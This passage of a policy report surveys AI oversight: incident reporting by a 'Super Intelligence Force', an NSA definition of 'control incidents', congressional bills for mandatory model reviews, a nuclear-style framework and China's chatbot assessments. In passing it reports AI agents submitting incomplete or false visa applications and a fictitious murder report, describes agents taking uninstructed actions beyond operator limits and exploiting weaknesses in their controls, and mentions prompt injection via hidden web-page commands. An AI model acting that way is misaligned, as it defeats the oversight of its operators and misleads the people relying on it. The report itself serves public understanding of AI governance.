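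However, Clayton has gone further than the Pentagon on accident reporting. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports, after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the force said notifying the government was "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to do so. No law backs the requirement, so companies may reasonably be unsure what it covers.

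On October 16, the NSA and two civilian agencies issued voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a case in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system itself causes a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident somebody attacks a computer system.

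The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page it reads. The distinction helps engineers because preventing such tricks requires different fixes from preventing an agent from disobeying its instructions. It could also let a company blame an outsider for an embarrassing failure, so an independent investigator would need to see the records.

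The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also advise a risk assessment before each training run, and say that work should start or resume only when the company's own leaders are satisfied with it. The NSA helped write this advice to slow down and check, even though it belongs to the same department that Hegseth told to accept imperfect alignment. Security bodies evidently do not all treat urgency the same way, but companies can ignore the agencies' advice.

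### Bills that would make reviews compulsory

Two proposals in Congress would go further than the measures already in force:

| | Legal force | What the government would learn | Who could hold up a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary | Hacking abilities, from up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under the order itself |
| October practices | Voluntary | Incidents that companies choose to report | The company |
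| S. 5601 | Bill, September 29 | Security measures and incidents at large Pentagon suppliers | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | Bill, November 10 | A model's dangerous abilities, training and safety tests | The NSA, for up to 60 days or until the developer makes changes |

S. 5601 would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the developer of their model had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the defense secretary would then have a week to tell Congress's armed services committees. This would let Congress learn of an accident even if the Pentagon wanted to keep it quiet. But most of the bill deals with espionage, theft and sabotage, and less of it covers models that misbehave on their own.

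The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review AI models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing at the agency could lead to models being released before their reviews were finished. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

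The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, but it would have conflicting interests when reviewing AI models. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds unknown security flaws could be valuable to it. It also belongs to the Defense Department, whose secretary wants new models in use within 30 days. An NSA review could therefore be independent of the AI companies but not of a department that wants to use their models quickly.

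### Treating AI like nuclear material

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have security and health agencies help design the rules and independent examiners enforce them. It builds on the rules for nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each higher level would require stronger safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models. AI for high-risk military missions would need independent testing before use, as new weapons do.

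That last requirement is nearly the opposite of treating tests as blockers. Meeting it would also require testers, and the Pentagon's independent test office has lost half its staff.

The proposal would also penalize contractors that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company that builds military equipment to government specifications is often protected from lawsuits over the design, provided it warned the government of the dangers it knew about. This condition covers only known dangers, so a company that never looked for a danger has nothing to disclose. The protection probably would not cover a general-purpose AI model, since no agency specified its design, but a clear law would settle the question.

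The comparison with nuclear material is limited because AI has no equivalent quantity to measure. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, starting from how much radioactive material each one holds, and inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing. The computing power used to train an AI model is easy to measure, but a smaller model trained later can be more dangerous than a larger old one, and a thief can copy a model while leaving the original in place.

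The government also built the first nuclear bombs itself and owned all the country's fissile material until 1964, so it could set rules for the nuclear industry before private companies had much to lose. But AI companies already have millions of customers, and the Pentagon depends on them for its own systems. Shutting down a leading model would disrupt ordinary businesses and the government's own work, which makes such an order harder to give.

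The case for embedded examiners depends much less on the comparison, because an inspector on site can notice a skipped test or a suppressed complaint whatever the hazard is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. At Boeing, by contrast, many of the people who checked safety for the regulator were Boeing employees.

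### State control in China

China's leading AI models also come mostly from companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the state has more ways to control those companies. It holds small stakes with special rights in parts of some technology firms, and the Communist Party has committees inside many of them. In 2025 journalists reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports to protect its secrets.

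Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a chatbot to the public. A 2024 standard requires that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers be acceptable and that the model refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. China therefore has an agreed test and a reviewer outside the company that can block a release, while the United States has neither. But much of the test is about political and other forbidden content, which suggests that a government with the power to enforce strict tests will not necessarily use that power to prevent accidents.

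The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public, including internal research and military systems. Chinese officials do recognize more serious dangers, and a national framework published in September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but the framework is guidance and not law. An engineer who thought a laboratory was ignoring those dangers would have few safe ways to say so.

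The Chinese military may test its AI systems carefully, and it has its own reasons to want weapons that commanders can control, but foreigners have almost no way to check how carefully it tests. An American official who already believes the two countries are in an AI race is likely to assume that Chinese testing is hasty and to treat that as a reason to shorten American tests.
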